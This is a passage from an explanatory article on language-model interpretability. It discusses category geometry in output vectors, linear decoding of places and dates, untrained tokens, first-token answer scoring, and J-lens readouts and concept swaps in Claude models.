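To test this in Gemma 2B, Park and colleagues took 593 categories of nouns from WordNet, fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words, and tested it on the rest. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the left-out members scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. After they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the left-out members scored close to 0 too. The differences b − a were also nearly perpendicular to a, as predicted.

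In another test, adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs. But each change is an inner product of fixed vectors, so it is the same for every text, and the test gives no evidence that the model's layers use the hierarchy.

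Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the right angles appear almost everywhere. They found the same geometry when they ran the same code on nonsense categories, each made up of about 100 unrelated things, and on a random, untrained output matrix. "Joy" words were also roughly perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

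*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* attributes this to whitening, which pushes token vectors towards right angles. With at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the vectors perpendicular. Suppose "hole", "coffee" and "king" have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and we invent a category that contains all three, with "hole" as its only subcategory. The category's vector a is the average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the subcategory's vector b is (1, 0, 0). Both a · a and a · b are 1/3, so the equation holds even though the category is meaningless. (The paper's worked example uses the sum instead of the average, which makes the equation fail.) Gemma 2B has only 2,048 dimensions for 256,000 tokens, but random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are still nearly perpendicular, with cosines of around 0.02.

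This objection greatly weakens the evidence from right angles, but it doesn't explain the results for left-out words, because shuffled vectors fail that test. In the version of the study published in 2025, Park and colleagues also tested the angles more strictly by drawing a separate 70% of the words for each category. About 30% of the bird words used for b are then missing from the list used for a. If the vectors were meaningless, those words would have inner products of about zero with a, and a · b would fall to about 0.7 times a · a. For perpendicular tokens and an animal list twice as long as the bird list, this gives a cosine of about −0.24 between a and b − a. The shuffled vectors gave clearly negative cosines, around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. So the bird words missing from the animal list still had roughly the inner products with a that animal words would have.

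The categories are therefore real, but they may come only from word associations. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in WordNet also occur near each other more often. For example, "tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism". Suppose a table lists the strength of association among four words, with 1 for a word and itself, 0.4 for "bird" and "fish" or "tree" and "flower", and 0.1 for an animal and a plant. After the pattern that all four words share, the strongest pattern in the table separates the animals from the plants, with an eigenvalue of 1.2. The patterns that separate bird from fish and tree from flower each have an eigenvalue of 0.6. Vectors built from such a table separate broad groups first and finer ones later, like the factors that Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied.

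Nava and Wyart checked this prediction on many WordNet trees of 15 words each. The main patterns in Gemma 2B's output vectors matched the predicted ones much better than they did after shuffling. Artificial vectors computed only from a formula for how association falls with distance also reproduced the near-right angles. Their theory covers word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and does not explain how a transformer learns the same pattern. Nava and Wyart also left out words with several senses and words without a token of their own, so the tests don't cover "black hole".

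### Places and dates in simple word vectors

A list of categories is modest knowledge. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear decoders to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from the hidden states of Llama 2. They described such representations as "the basic ingredients of a world model". They also noted that earlier researchers had recovered rough coordinates from word vectors, so some of the result may not require a language model.

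Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on the same 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures with static vectors, which are the same in every context. For a name of several words, the simplest method averaged the words' vectors. Another method used Wikipedia2Vec, which also learns a vector for each Wikipedia article and so has one for each place or person. The table gives the median error and the share of the variation (R²) that a linear decoder explained for names left out of its training.

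| Vectors | Latitude, R² | Longitude, R² | Error in km | Year of death, R² | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, whole name | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia 2.8B, hidden state | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 2 7B, hidden state | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

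Simple averages already explain about half or more of the variation. Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors best tracked position and found indirect clues to longitude. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to names of American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue".

The second and third rows also bear on multi-token concepts. The vector for a whole name does much better than the average of the vectors for its words, though both come from the same method and text. Averaging the language models' own input vectors over a name's tokens gave an R² of 0.52 to 0.60, close to the results for averaged static vectors. The comparison favours the whole-name vectors, however, because someone has already matched each name to the right article, while a language model has to work this out from the name alone. The place names also come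 from Wikipedia. Barenholtz didn't test output vectors, so the figures show only what a fixed vector can hold.

Much of the language models' advantage comes from sorting names into large groups. Guessing the average latitude of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude. Within a country, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for GloVe. No method ordered people's years of death well within a century. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the decoder's training, every method did worse on that continent than guessing the average position. This test is harsh, since even a good internal map might not let a linear decoder extrapolate from Europe and Asia to the Americas.

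Another result suggests that Llama 2's hidden states contain more detail than the first decoder recovered. Barenholtz removed everything from them that a country label could linearly predict and trained a new decoder on the rest. The new decoder could no longer locate places on the globe, but the correlation between its predictions and latitude within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55. The first decoder presumably fit mainly the differences between countries because they account for most of the error.

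Similar doubts apply to concepts that a text never names. An Anthropic study decoded characters' emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories whose writer wasn't allowed to name the emotion. Barenholtz used another set of stories about 12 emotions, written under the same rule. Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of them, compared with 8% for guessing. A story that can't use the word "grief" can still mention funerals and tears. Similarly, a decoder could detect "black hole" in a passage that never uses the phrase, just from its mentions of gravity, stars and light.

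### Tokens that training hardly touched

Output vectors can show that a token seldom or never occurred in the training text. Training adds hidden states to a token's vector only where that token comes next, so if a token never occurs, training only subtracts them. The model soon gives all such tokens similar, tiny probabilities, so their vectors move in nearly the same way. The vectors start from different random numbers, but after enough training this shared movement can outweigh those differences and leave them pointing in similar directions.

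Vocabularies often include reserved entries that no training text contains. To find other tokens missing from the training text, a researcher can average the output vectors of these entries and look for tokens close to the average. In an untied model, the input vectors can also help identify such tokens, because the input vector of a token that never occurs gets no gradient from the text and keeps its initial direction.

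Unused tokens can arise when developers build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has a token for the Reddit username SolidGoldMagikarp. A row that looks untrained is a good reason to test whether the model can read or repeat its token.

But a token's row is evidence of how much the model was exposed to that token, which is different from whether it learned a particular fact. The rows for "black" and "hole" would be well trained even if the training text covered black paint and golf holes but never black holes. Likewise, a scientist's name can consist of common tokens even if the full name never occurred in the training text. Conversely, if "HOLE" in capitals has its own token and hardly ever occurs, its row may look untrained although the model has learned a lot about holes from the lower-case word.

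### Scoring an answer by its first token

The most direct way to test whether a model would assert something is to ask it. A common shortcut is to run the model once on the question and compare the probabilities it gives to the first token of each possible answer. This works if every answer is a single token, but it can fail for longer answers.

One problem is that different answers can share a first token. Suppose a question describes a collapsed star, and the model gives these probabilities:

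| Answer | First token | Rest of the answer, given the first token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| black hole | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| neutron star | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

"Black" is the most likely first token, with a probability of 0.50, but half of that probability belongs to continuations other than "black hole", such as "black dwarf". "Neutron star" is more likely than "black hole" as a complete answer.

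The other problem is that one answer can have several wordings. The model might begin with "A" (as in "A black hole") with a probability of 0.6, with "It" (as in "It's a black hole") at 0.3, and with "black" at only 0.05. A score based on "black" would suggest that the model hardly knows the answer, even if it gives the right one 95% of the time. The quantity of interest is a sum over all acceptable wordings w:

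p(answer | question) = Σ_w p(w | question)

where the probability of each wording is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Nobody can list every wording, so in practice a researcher has to sample complete answers and judge their meaning.

Both problems affect the test in which Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B new tokens for whole words. Counting only the new token leaves out cases where the model was about to spell the right word with its old tokens, but also counting the word's old first token includes cases where that token would have begun a different word.

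The tests by Gong and colleagues indicate roughly how large the first problem is. Models given the correct first token of a concept still failed to complete its name exactly about 10% of the time. Some of those completions may have been acceptable alternatives, so the actual error rate may be lower.

Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, because each answer is labelled with a single-token letter. But they test whether the model can recognise the right answer in a list, and it might not produce that answer without one.

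### When a word is missing from a readout

Hidden states raise the same problem, since a model may use a property without its name appearing in a readout. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this by showing Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after each of two questions and comparing the J-lens readouts over the passage. One question asked the model to predict the next word, and the other asked it to name a property of the text, such as its tense or the part of speech of the next word.

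In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict it, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readouts. When asked for the part of speech, it answered "adjective", and related tokens appeared at three positions in the passage. Similarly, the word "past" appeared only when the question was about when the events took place, but the model's predictions for the next word were in the right tense in both cases.

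The model therefore had the grammatical information under both questions, but the question changed whether that information was in a form the J-lens could show. The first readout alone could wrongly suggest that the model couldn't tell an adjective from a verb.

An experiment on line lengths, using 11 passages with line breaks at a regular width, gave an even clearer contrast. To continue such a passage correctly, a model has to track how many characters are on each line. The model placed the breaks correctly on nearly every trial, but numbers were almost entirely absent from the readouts. When asked for the line length of one passage, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. When asked for only the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the answer contained no number.

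The team also swapped the J-lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The answer "46" became "65" and "F" became "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. A swap can do little where the readout shows no numbers, so the unchanged breaks are weaker evidence than the model's ability to place them without numbers appearing in the readout.

### When a word is present

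A word in a readout may be only part of a longer word. "Edly" appeared in the readouts for "crookedly", and "black" could come from "blackmail". A complete word can also just reflect the wording of the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept sometimes appeared in the readouts, though less often than when they told the models to think about it. It almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it. A prompt about black holes could therefore put "hole" into a readout without the model knowing any physics.

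A correct word can also be present in a task that doesn't depend on it. The Anthropic team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the currency used before the euro, it named the franc instead of the peseta.

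The same swap had no effect when the model only had to continue the passage, which it still did in fluent Spanish. The model also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the readouts for all of these tasks. The experiment covered eight passages, and the researchers made the swap at the positions of the question. The model could therefore still infer the language from the words of the passage, so the result shows only that these tasks didn't depend on the direction for "Spanish" at those positions.

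### What a concept swap adds

Swapping one concept for another inside the model can give evidence that the model uses the concept, which a readout alone can't. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from "8" to "6", although neither animal is named in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one, the swap made the matching new answer the model's first choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

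The effect appears in rhyming verse as well as in factual questions. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "the coming fight". Swapping the direction for "fight" with the one for "light" at every position changed the ending to "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, from "coming" to "morning", so the model had already fitted that word to the rhyme it was about to write.

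But the direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", because the two words are associated. The swap would then insert the new answer directly, without the model having to work it out. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the intermediate concept and the answer separately at different depths. The concept swap began to work earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model represents the animal first, then uses it to work out the number of legs.

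They also swapped one country for another, such as France for China, in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. If several parts of the model use the same representation, the same swap should change all of these answers. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

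The failures are hard to interpret. The model may do small calculations without using these directions, or the J-lens directions for numbers may be inaccurate. A swap can also fail because the model hasn't learned the correct new answer. For example, if it had learned that ants have eight legs, replacing the spider with an ant would not change its answer. Multi-token concepts also require finding an accurate direction, and the success of the swaps by Gong and colleagues varied widely between models.

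A successful swap shows that the model can get from "ant" to "6" when the prompt leaves a blank to fill and the experiment changes the hidden state in a way that might never occur naturally. It doesn't show that the model would state the fact in a conversation. A different question, or a user who insists that ants have eight legs, might lead to another answer.

The form of the test can change the result even within one model. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 then answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, about as well as before. On TriviaQA, where it has to write the answer itself, it scored well below the unmodified Haiku 4.5. With the strongest version of the change, it got almost none of the two-step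 questions right. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, probably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text.
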